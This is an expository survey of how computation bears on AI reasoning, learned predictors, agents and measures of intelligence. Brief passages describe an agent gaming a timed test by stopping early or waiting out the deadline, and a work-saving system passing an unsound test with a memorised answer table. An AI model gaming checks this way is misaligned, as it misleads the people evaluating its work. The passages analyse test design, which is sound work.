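Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and have to decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto show that if a model can forecast how much further reasoning would improve its answer, this becomes a Pandora's box problem with a known best stopping rule. The forecast is the difficult part. When to stop also depends on how much the user minds waiting. A programmer waiting for a suggestion may want an answer in two seconds, while someone checking a proof may accept an hour. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that training cannot fix the right balance between speed and answer quality in advance, and that users should control it when they run the model.

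Too much reasoning can waste tokens and even make the answer worse, according to research reviewed in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026). Developers have tried to adjust the effort automatically. One system in the review, Ares, sets the reasoning effort for each step of an agent's work, and used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. Another, BoundaryRouter, decides whether a model can answer a question directly or needs to work as a full agent with tools.

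Yin and Feng studied agents that edit software. Such an agent may read a whole project before changing one line if it is cautious, or miss a file that also needs changing if it is hasty. Yin and Feng's method, E3, quickly estimates the size of the task from the wording of the request and at most one search. It then tries the smallest plan that might work, and looks at more of the project only if a check fails.

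The first experiment compared E3 with other policies on 121 editing tasks in a simulator, without using a language model. Every policy could make any edit once it had seen the relevant code, so the policies differed only in what they looked at. The cost is a weighted total of time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

| Policy | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 |
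| Fixed routine of search, edit and test | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 |
| Cheapest sufficient plan | 100% | 11.7 |

E3's headline 85% reduction in cost is relative to a policy that reads every file by design. Adaptive retrieval is a more informative comparison because it already adjusts its effort to what its searches find. E3 cost 16% less than adaptive retrieval overall, but more on the hardest third of the tasks, where it often started with too small a plan.

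Checking and expanding the plan mattered more to E3's success than the initial estimate. Without the ability to expand its plan, E3 succeeded on only 85.1% of the tasks. Without the initial estimate, it still solved them all but used about 20% more resources. When Yin and Feng reworded the requests to defeat the estimator, the estimator's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 66.9%, but E3 still solved every task and used only 8.7% more resources.

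Trying a quick attempt first is a good bet when quick attempts often succeed. If a quick attempt takes one minute and works 80% of the time, and a thorough one takes ten minutes, trying the quick one first takes three minutes on average. If the quick attempt works only 5% of the time, this takes 10.5 minutes on average, and the agent should go straight to the thorough attempt. The calculation assumes that the agent notices when the quick attempt has failed. Software tests often reveal this, but an agent writing a legal opinion or a market forecast may have no such check, and a poor estimate of the difficulty could then do much more harm.

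The gains were much smaller with a real model. Yin and Feng gave GPT-4o five editing tasks in a real software library and ran each task three times under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Successful runs | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 80% | 98,611 | 192 seconds |
| Ordinary loop of reasoning and acting | 100% | 83,878 | 166 seconds |
| E3 | 93% | 80,503 | 158 seconds |

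Even when told to read everything, GPT-4o opened only one to four files per task on average. E3 used 4% fewer tokens than the ordinary loop overall, though it used 35% fewer on one renaming task and 35% more on another. The provider's limit on token use caused E3's only failure and one of the three failures under the "read everything" instructions. Those three failures were all on the hardest task, so extra reading did not make the agent more reliable there.

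Fifteen runs per method are too few to establish a 4% saving, and GPT-4o is far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. The live test still suggests that the simulator exaggerated the waste. These results don't show whether a newer agent would waste less because it judges difficulty better, or waste more because it can work for much longer before anything stops it.

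## Learned models and the trade between training and run-time computation

Besides stopping at the right moment, an agent can save run-time computation through amortisation, which means doing most of the work during training and reusing the result on later tasks. Attempts to build a working AIXI have moved towards amortisation. The first practical version did much of its computing just before each action, by simulating possible futures. Later researchers trained neural networks to produce predictions and even plans in a single pass.

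### A version of AIXI for small games

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the two parts of AIXI that no computer can run: the mixture over all environment programs and the search through all plans. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, ran on an ordinary workstation.

The agent considers prediction suffix trees instead of programs. It writes its history as bits, and each tree uses up to D of the most recent bits to select a leaf. The leaf stores how many zeros and ones have followed that context. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a one with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three zeros and seven ones give 68%. A tree's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe its shape, much as in the Solomonoff prior.

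There are 458,330 tree shapes for contexts of up to five bits and about 10¹⁸¹ for contexts of up to ten. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact weighted average over all of them without listing them. At each node, it averages two probabilities for the bits seen there, one that treats those bits alike and one that first sorts them by one more bit of context. The same rule applies at the next node down, so contexts of up to D bits require only D + 1 updates per bit. Veness and colleagues used contexts of 32 to 96 bits.

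The agent plans by sampling:

1. Starting from the current history, choose actions with a version of UCT, which favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that few simulations have tried.
2. Draw each percept at random from the learned model's predictions.
3. On leaving the part of the search tree built so far, add a node and take random actions until the simulation has reached a fixed number of cycles.
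4. Add up the rewards and update the average at every node along the path.
5. Repeat until time runs out, then take the action with the highest average.

In one game, a mouse with four actions and 16 possible observations looks for cheese in a maze. An exhaustive search eight cycles ahead would consider about 3 × 10¹⁴ sequences of actions and observations, even ignoring rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW played almost optimally with 500 simulations per action. The table shows what it needed for near-optimal play in this and three other games.

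| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger (listen, then choose a door) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent learned every game without being told the rules. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, where it could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

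The agent has AIXI's structure but not its generality. Suppose an environment outputs a one every thousand bits and zeros in between. A very short program can produce this sequence, but a tree with a 96-bit context can't count to a thousand. After 96 zeros in a row, its best prediction is a 1 in 904 chance that the next bit is a one. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

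A short planning horizon also weakens exploration. AIXI tries an uncertain action when enough cycles remain for it to benefit from what it learns. MC-AIXI-CTW planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead in these experiments and ignored any later benefit, so Veness and colleagues had to make it take random actions while it was learning.

### Networks trained on random programs

If a universal machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, its output follows the Solomonoff prior by definition. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used such outputs as training data. A network trained to predict them minimizes its average loss when its predictions match those of Solomonoff's predictor. In the limit of unlimited data and capacity, and if training succeeds, the network would converge to that predictor without running any candidate programs at prediction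 time.

In practice, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells or 256 output symbols. The networks' target was therefore a computable prior with a resource bound. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers also changed the probabilities of the instructions, which increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that the prior remains universal after such changes under mild conditions, although changing the probabilities amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

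Each network trained on 64 million sequences. No one can compare the results with Solomonoff's predictor directly, so the clearest test used data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is exactly optimal. The largest transformer matched it almost perfectly. Larger networks did better on random programs. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and doing arithmetic.

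The match broke down when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers performed very poorly, whereas context tree weighting works at any length. A network can therefore match an ideal predictor on data like its training data without having learned a general method.

### Small errors and rare environments

Even on familiar data, a trained network only approximates the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the ideal's guarantee remains. Suppose the network needs at most η more bits than the ideal to encode an entire sequence, on average over the training environments. In an environment with weight w, its total squared error is then at most about

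1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The second term can be very large. If w is 2⁻³⁰ and η is only 0.001 bits, the limit is about 1.2 million, compared with about 21 for the exact mixture. Li and Teng proved that errors of this order occur for some predictors. They alter an ideal predictor so that it guesses at random for a long stretch, but only after one very rare opening. This barely changes the average loss because the opening almost never occurs, but in an environment that always begins this way, the predictor always guesses at random for the whole stretch.

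When environments are weighted by how often they appear in training, the average extra error is only proportional to η. A low average loss is therefore good evidence about performance on common tasks but poor evidence about performance on rare ones. The η/w term is also a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks, since making an environment a thousand times more common in training reduces the term a thousandfold if η stays the same.

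### Pretraining as universal compression

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Internet text comes from many different processes, such as people writing code, proofs and stories. To predict it well, a network has to infer from the text so far which kind of process is producing it. If training found the best possible predictor, it would be a Bayesian mixture over all these processes. The more varied the processes are, the closer the mixture would come to Solomonoff's.

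The evidence is strong where networks can be compared with an exact method. Networks trained on coins whose bias changes without warning came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact method's total loss over 256 flips. Their predictions also reset just after a change, as the exact method's do.

For language models, the evidence is indirect and comes from how well they compress data, since any predictor can serve as a compressor. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC.

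These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test files held only one gigabyte. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to compete when their parameters are included in the compressed size. Some with up to 20 million parameters did, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. How much the model's size matters depends on how many files it is used to compress, because a single stored copy can serve all of them.

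The claim that pretraining approximates universal prediction is still a conjecture, because nobody can calculate the exact mixture for internet text or how far a model is from it. The review by Genewein and colleagues also cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which large language models systematically broke a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Such failures show that real models fall measurably short of the best possible result of training, but they don't refute the theory, because it describes only that best result.

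### Planning as prediction

An agent can also replace some of its planning with prediction. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Elliot Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions just as it predicts percepts. AIXI evaluates every possible plan, whereas Self-AIXI evaluates only its possible next actions, assuming that it will then behave as it predicts. Each choice improves slightly on its usual behaviour, and it learns from these improved choices. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's. Self-AIXI still uses mixtures over all computable environments and policies, so it cannot be run as a program.

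In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict how Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search, would rate chess moves. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds to rate each of about 15 billion moves in positions from 10 million games, or about 24 years of engine time in total. The largest network had 270 million parameters and could rate a move in one pass. It played at grandmaster level, with a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

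Memorisation can't explain the result, because most positions in real games and all the test puzzles were new to the network. According to the same review, the network did not fully match Stockfish. "Without search" means that the program around the network does no search, but some search may still take place inside the network. In a different chess network, Leela Chess Zero, researchers found layers that represent positions several moves ahead.

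### What learning adds when answers are checkable

If a program can check answers, an agent needs no training to succeed eventually. It can list every possible proof, for instance, until one passes. Achille and Soatto therefore measure the value of learning in this setting by how much faster the agent finds an answer. Their main equation is

log₂(maximum speed-up) = I(h : D) = K(h) − K(h | D)

Here h is the solution, including the steps that lead to it, and D is the training data. The equation holds up to small corrections. It follows the reasoning behind Levin search, where each bit removed from a solver's description halves the search time.

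Suppose a solution takes 60 bits to describe from scratch but only 20 bits for an agent that has the training data. The solution and the data share 40 bits of information, so the data can make the search about 2^40, or a trillion, times faster.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so Achille and Soatto needed a measure of time that lucky guesses could not distort. They define the "proper time" of a solution as

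τ = (number of steps) / (probability that the model takes those steps)

smallest over all the paths that reach the answer. A 1,000-token solution that a model writes once in a thousand attempts has a proper time of a million. A model that guesses half of a secret key and searches for the rest has shorter successful runs, but they are rarer in the same proportion, so its proper time stays the same.

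Running a model until it finishes can take far longer than τ. If a model answers in 1,000 tokens 99% of the time and otherwise never stops, its average running time is infinite, although τ is about 1,010 tokens. A surrounding program has to cut off long attempts and start new ones.

The speed-up also has a ceiling. It cannot exceed 2 to the power K(q), where q is the process that generates both the training data and the new tasks. Data from a very simple process soon have nothing more to teach. Achille and Soatto conclude that the benefit of learning keeps growing only if the source of the data is effectively unlimited in complexity. They assume that the information two samples of human text share grows as a power β of their length, a conjecture known as Hilberg's law. They then derive, for a solution of T tokens and a training set of n tokens,

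log speed-up = T^β − β × T / n^(1 − β)

With T = 10,000 and β = 0.5, this gives 50 for 10,000 training tokens and 95 for a million, and the limit is 100. (The formula leaves out constants, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful.)

This framework implies that a model with unlimited computation can use brute force to solve every task whose solutions can be checked, without learning anything useful for other tasks. Achille and Soatto call such a model a "savant". A model has to learn structure from its data only when it has to save time.

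The most restrictive assumption is that the agent has a reliable checker. In most real problems, a system must also learn what counts as a good answer, and Achille and Soatto say that their theory does not cover this case. An imperfect checker makes brute-force search worse than useless, because a long enough search will find a program that passes weak tests and still does the wrong thing. The agent must also be able to undo failed attempts, as in Schmidhuber's OOPS.

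The equation gives a maximum that nobody can calculate for real data, because K is not computable. A learner with limited training may extract much less, and epiplexity is meant to measure this gap.

### Measurements of the trade

Andy Jones measured the trade between training and run-time computation in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style players of different sizes for the board game Hex and varied how much they searched before each move. A player with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the point where it hardly searched at all.

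Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the player will be used. Suppose training takes 1,000 hours and each move then takes 15 seconds. If training for 10,000 hours instead saved about 14 seconds per move, the extra training would save more time than it took after about 2.3 million moves. A popular website could reach that number, but it is far more than one person would play.

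In reasoning models, training and run-time computation have often increased together. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers to checkable problems. During this training, the model's share of correct first answers on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It learned, in part, to make use of a longer computation. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score further, to 86.7%, but required 64 times as much run-time computation. Models of late 2026 are far stronger, but R1-Zero shows how training and run-time computation can work together to improve results.

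Prices are a rougher measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) cites two estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023. One is a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and the other is an average factor of 13 per year. Better-trained models that need less run-time computation account for some of this fall, but so do better chips, more efficient software and competition between providers.

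### Why transformers write out their reasoning

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. With 100 layers, it can do at most 100 rounds of computation, each depending on the one before, to produce the next token, whether the problem is easy or hard.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any problem a fixed-depth transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve in one pass belongs to TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using majority-vote gates. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If so, there are problems with fast step-by-step algorithms that such a transformer cannot solve in one pass on long enough inputs, however well it is trained.

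The depth limit can take effect slowly, because the depth a computation needs can grow much more slowly than its number of steps. To track five cups through 1,000 swaps, a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish after about ten rounds. A million swaps would need only about 20. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can simulate any finite automaton for T steps with a depth proportional to log T. But no comparable shortcut is known for many other computations, such as encrypting a message a thousand times, with each result becoming the next input.

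Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit because each written token becomes input for the next pass. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to a million layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps they may write is polynomial in the input's length. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they gain very little. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

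Achille and Soatto give an example in which every step a model takes depends on something it wrote earlier. The model looks for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It tries 1 and −1, which fail, then 2, which works. It uses that result to factor the polynomial and finds the other zeros, 5 and −12.

The steps also serve as memory, but a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Models sometimes do better even when they write only dots before answering. The dots allow more parallel computation, but they can't pass on an intermediate result, so they don't provide the long chain of dependent steps that written reasoning does.

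### Small networks that reuse their layers

Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that a network can also gain depth by applying the same layers repeatedly. It can then keep its intermediate results as long lists of numbers instead of having to put them into words.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It stores a puzzle, a current answer and a scratch state. In each round, it updates the scratch state six times and then the answer once. Three rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps, so it runs at most 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers in sequence.

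After training on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and altered copies of them, the model solved 87% of new ones. A separately trained version scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Those were strong results at the time for such a small network. The design trades program length for running time by doing a lot of computation with few stored numbers. However, each version handles only the kind of puzzle it trained on, so the results don't show that a small network could replace the broad knowledge of a large one.

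### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it can. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs such a flow for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays bounded.

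OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. On this problem, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

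The run used 130 billion tokens, or about 2³⁷. A blind search that tested one candidate per token could have covered only proofs of up to about 37 bits, or five characters of text. The published proof is more than 100 pages long. By the reasoning of Achille and Soatto, what the model had learned must have made nearly all of that search unnecessary.

Solving an easier problem also helped. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found that smooth flows can break down there as well. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The two problems formed a short training sequence of the kind Ray Solomonoff had recommended. OpenAI's staff also moved agents over from other problems, passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

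The run therefore can't show how training and run-time computation trade off. OpenAI did not say how much computation the training took, or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the run's cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If it fell fourfold a year for six years, the same run would cost about $1,600.

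A proof found this way may not give people much insight. Sunehag reports that, a few days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that such problems matter mainly as a way to develop understanding. Tao thought a solution from an autonomous system whose work stayed out of public view would add almost nothing to mathematics. The early follow-up is more encouraging. A paper posted the next day used a language model to study the Lean proof and build a further result on it, and another study explained part of the construction more accessibly.

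## Measures of intelligence that count computation

OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Measures of intelligence differ in whether they count this computation. The best-known formal measure gives full credit for a result no matter how much computation it took. Later proposals limit the agent's time, divide its performance by the computation used, or plot performance against computation.

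### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum.

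The measure favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a much simpler program would score higher if it recorded which action had earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeated that action. It would do badly at chess, but it could exploit basic patterns in many environments.

Simple environments dominate the total. One environment with a 10-bit program has as much weight as a million environments with 30-bit programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The weights also depend on the reference machine, as they do for AIXI.

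The formula has no term for time, memory or energy. Two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second over each choice and the other takes a billion years, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. The measure does account for how much experience an agent needs, since an agent that learns a pattern in fewer cycles usually has more reward left to collect.

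Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that a practical test might use Levin's Kt instead, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length. This would give less weight to environments that are slow to run, but it would not limit how long the agent could think.

### The case for leaving cost out

People usually judge intelligence by what someone achieves. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the example of a rat with human-level abilities. They still call it a key goal of AI to get the most intelligence per unit of computation, which makes sense only if intelligence and computation are separate quantities.

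They also defend using a definition that nobody can turn directly into a test, by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. It is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that every test of it will be imperfect.

Leaving computation out of the measure also gives the scale a clear maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. A measure that penalized computation would need a different upper limit, which would depend on the penalty per step.

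### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected that ignoring computation makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search might then count as intelligent. They designed a test for agents of any speed. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, and longer tests give better estimates.

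Its environments respond quickly and give rewards between −1 and 1. An agent's choices can always affect later rewards, and an agent that acts at random earns 0 on average.

Adding up the rewards earned within a time limit would favour fast agents that were only slightly better than chance. Averaging the rewards over the agent's actions avoids this, but an agent that has learned nothing can then score well by acting at random and stopping when it is ahead. If each random action earns +1 or −1 with equal odds, an agent that acts quickly and stops as soon as its total is positive will average about 0.57.

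Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore average only the earliest rewards when an agent stops early:

rewards counted = actions taken × (time of last action / time allowed), rounded down

An agent that acts ten times in the first second of a 20-second session and then stops scores 0, since 10 × 1/20 rounds down to 0. This penalty for stopping early works less well if the agent knows when the session will end. The agent can get ahead, wait, and act once more just before the deadline, so that all the rewards from before the wait count.

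The full test adapts to the agent:

1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a session of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at that level and let the agent interact with it until the session ends.
3. If the average reward was r, multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2.
4. Make the next session 50% longer and return to step 2.
5. When the examiner stops the test, report the average of r over all sessions.

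Step 3 makes it harder to cheat by staying at an easy level. If any negative reward lowered the level by a full step, an agent could alternate between scores of 1 and −0.01 and average about 0.5 without facing a difficult environment. Under the actual rule, a score of 1 raises the level by half, and the agent needs a score of −2/3 to bring it back down. An agent that alternates between these two scores averages only about 0.17.

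Speed has a large and lasting effect on the score. Someone who needs a second per action can do nothing in the first 35 sessions, which take only three seconds in total, and each of them counts as a zero in the average. After ten minutes the test has completed 48 sessions, so even perfect play in the other 13 gives a score of only 0.27. After a year, the highest possible score would still be 0.53, because the sessions keep getting longer and few are added. A program that acts in less than a microsecond could score in every session.

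In 2011, people and a simple learning program took a prototype of the test and did about equally well. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Even with a sound treatment of time, a test needs environments that bring out the abilities that matter.

### Dividing by the resources used

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", a measure that divides an agent's success by the computational resources it uses. Success is how well the agent achieves goals, weighted by prior probabilities for the goals and environments it might face. A separate quantity measures how general the agent is, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

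An agent can score high on a simple ratio of goals achieved to computation used by doing very little. Suppose one agent achieves 90% of its goals with 10¹⁵ steps of computation, and another achieves 10% with 1,000 steps. The second agent's ratio is about 100 billion times higher. A thermostat could score higher than a person. A minimum standard of performance would exclude the thermostat, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

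An agent can also improve its ratio by using resources that the measure leaves out. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure efficiency in bits per joule, with separate figures for how much an agent learns about its environment and how much control it has. They show that if an agent is given blank memory and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted, the agent can in principle store information while releasing almost no heat. The ratio then has no upper limit. If the energy needed to prepare the memory for reuse is counted, the limit at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far beyond what current hardware achieves.

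Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that such figures are comparable only on the same benchmark and with the same accounting rules. Counting computation raises the same problem, because a chess program with an endgame table looks very efficient if the count leaves out the months spent building the table.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but the resource is information. Roughly, an agent's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

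difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The top line measures how far a task goes beyond what the agent's earlier experience would prepare it for. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after playing it ten times and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. By this measure, a developer cannot make a system more intelligent just by giving it more practice on the test.

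Chollet published a set of puzzles, called ARC, to test the idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, which are the only experience the solver gets on that puzzle. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Chollet's formula does not count computation, so a program can use search in place of insight. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made image operations. Those operations also encoded a good deal of the programmer's knowledge about the puzzles. In principle the formula counts this as built-in knowledge, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it in bits. Sunehag points out that Chollet's measure concerns the resources needed to acquire a skill, not those needed to use it.

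### Grasp: performance at every budget

Sunehag's own proposal replaces the single score with a description of what a system can do at every budget. It counts work, meaning the operations the system performs, and sets an allowance for outside information, such as a hint. The allowance matters because a long enough hint could contain the whole answer. For a given task, Sunehag defines three related quantities:

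- **Least work** is the smallest amount of work with which the system can reach a given standard, using the most helpful input within the allowance.
- **Work-bounded complexity** is the length of the shortest input that lets the system reach that standard within a given work budget.
- **Grasp** is the set of standards the system can reach with a given allowance and work budget. Keeping the allowance fixed and varying the budget gives the system's grasp profile.

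For example, suppose a checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a system tests strings in order until it finds the right one. If a hint gives the first λ bits, 2^(n−λ) strings remain, so each extra bit in the hint halves the search. In the worst case, when the right string comes last, a 40-bit search takes the following amounts of work.

| Bits given as a hint | Tests needed |
|---|---|
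| 0 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

The table also gives the work-bounded complexity. With a budget of 2²⁰ tests, or about a million, the system needs a 20-bit hint, and with a budget of 1,024 it needs 30 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the string, given the checking program, stays small however large n is, because a short search program can find it. The string looks complex only to a system that can't afford the search. (These figures describe this particular search method, and a cleverer one might need fewer tests.)

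The other example concerns reliability, since a language model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose one model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%. Suppose also that each attempt takes the same work and that a checker recognises a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ.

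| Required reliability | Attempts at 10% each | Attempts at 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 5 |
| 99% | 44 | 10 |

Both models can produce the answer, and they could do so with equal work if given the right words as a hint. The work differs only when they have to find the words themselves. A test that gave each model 50 attempts and recorded whether any succeeded would rate them almost equally. Achille and Soatto likewise call for scoring models by success per unit of time.

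Grasp counts operations, whereas Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test uses seconds. Moving a program to a computer ten times as fast can raise its test score, but its grasp stays the same because it performs the same operations.

### When neither system is better

One system has a better grasp of a task than another if it can reach every standard the other can, with no more work. Often neither system meets this condition. The table gives an invented example of two programs that solve the same set of problems on the same computer.

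| Time per problem | Quick program | Thorough program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70% | 20% |
| 1 minute | 75% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 76% | 95% |

The quick program needs less work to solve 70% of the problems, but only the thorough program can solve 95%. To rank them, a user must decide how much each time limit matters. If every problem allows either a second or an hour, the quick program does better when more than about 28% of the problems allow only a second. The actual share depends on the user's needs, so measuring the programs cannot determine it.

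Two systems can also be incomparable because each is better than the other at some tasks. Legg and Hutter avoid this by weighting every environment, so any two systems can be ranked, but the ranking depends on the weights.

A grasp profile is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. Sunehag calls a test sound if everything that passes it meets the real goal, and complete if everything that meets the real goal passes. Suppose a test checks a programmer's function on 100 inputs. The test is complete because any correct function will pass, but it is not sound because a table of the 100 expected answers will also pass. If the table takes less work to produce than a correct function, a system that tries to save work will produce the table and appear to have an excellent grasp of the problem.

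Sunehag proved that one fixed evaluator can have an endless series of levels that demand ever more work from a given system, so a test's scale need not have a ceiling. At each level, the evaluator finds every output the system could produce within the resource limits and accepts only a different one, much as a sequence defeats a predictor if each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. These tasks are artificial and have little to do with what people want from an intelligent system.

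### Scores against cost in practice

Published results for AI models have also begun to include computation or its cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs Chollet's puzzles as a benchmark, plots scores against cost per puzzle. In December 2024 it reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The foundation later estimated that the higher score cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

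Those models are now out of date, but they show that a score alone can miss large gains in efficiency. The best score rose by only three percentage points in a year, while the cost of reaching about that level fell by a factor of nearly 400.

Developers also often compare a new model with its predecessor by plotting scores against tokens used, as Sunehag notes. If the new model's curve is at least as high at every token budget, it is the better model on that benchmark for any user. If the curves cross, a headline score measured at the largest budget can mislead users with smaller budgets.

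Tokens and dollars are convenient but inexact measures of computational work. A token from a large model can take 100 times as much computation as one from a small model, and prices can fall without any change in the model. Curves based on either measure usually leave out training, so a developer can improve a model's curve by training it more beforehand. Sunehag treats the work needed to obtain a capable system as a separate quantity, called acquisition depth. It matters when comparing methods of building AI, though a buyer may reasonably ignore it.

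### Inside the definition or beside it?

Legg and Hutter would treat efficiency separately from the definition of intelligence. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition does not need to mention them. This argument holds for any agent that someone builds and tests in real time, since a chess player who thinks for too long loses the game. But it fails for their formula, in which the environment always waits for the agent to act and an agent that no computer could run gets the highest score.

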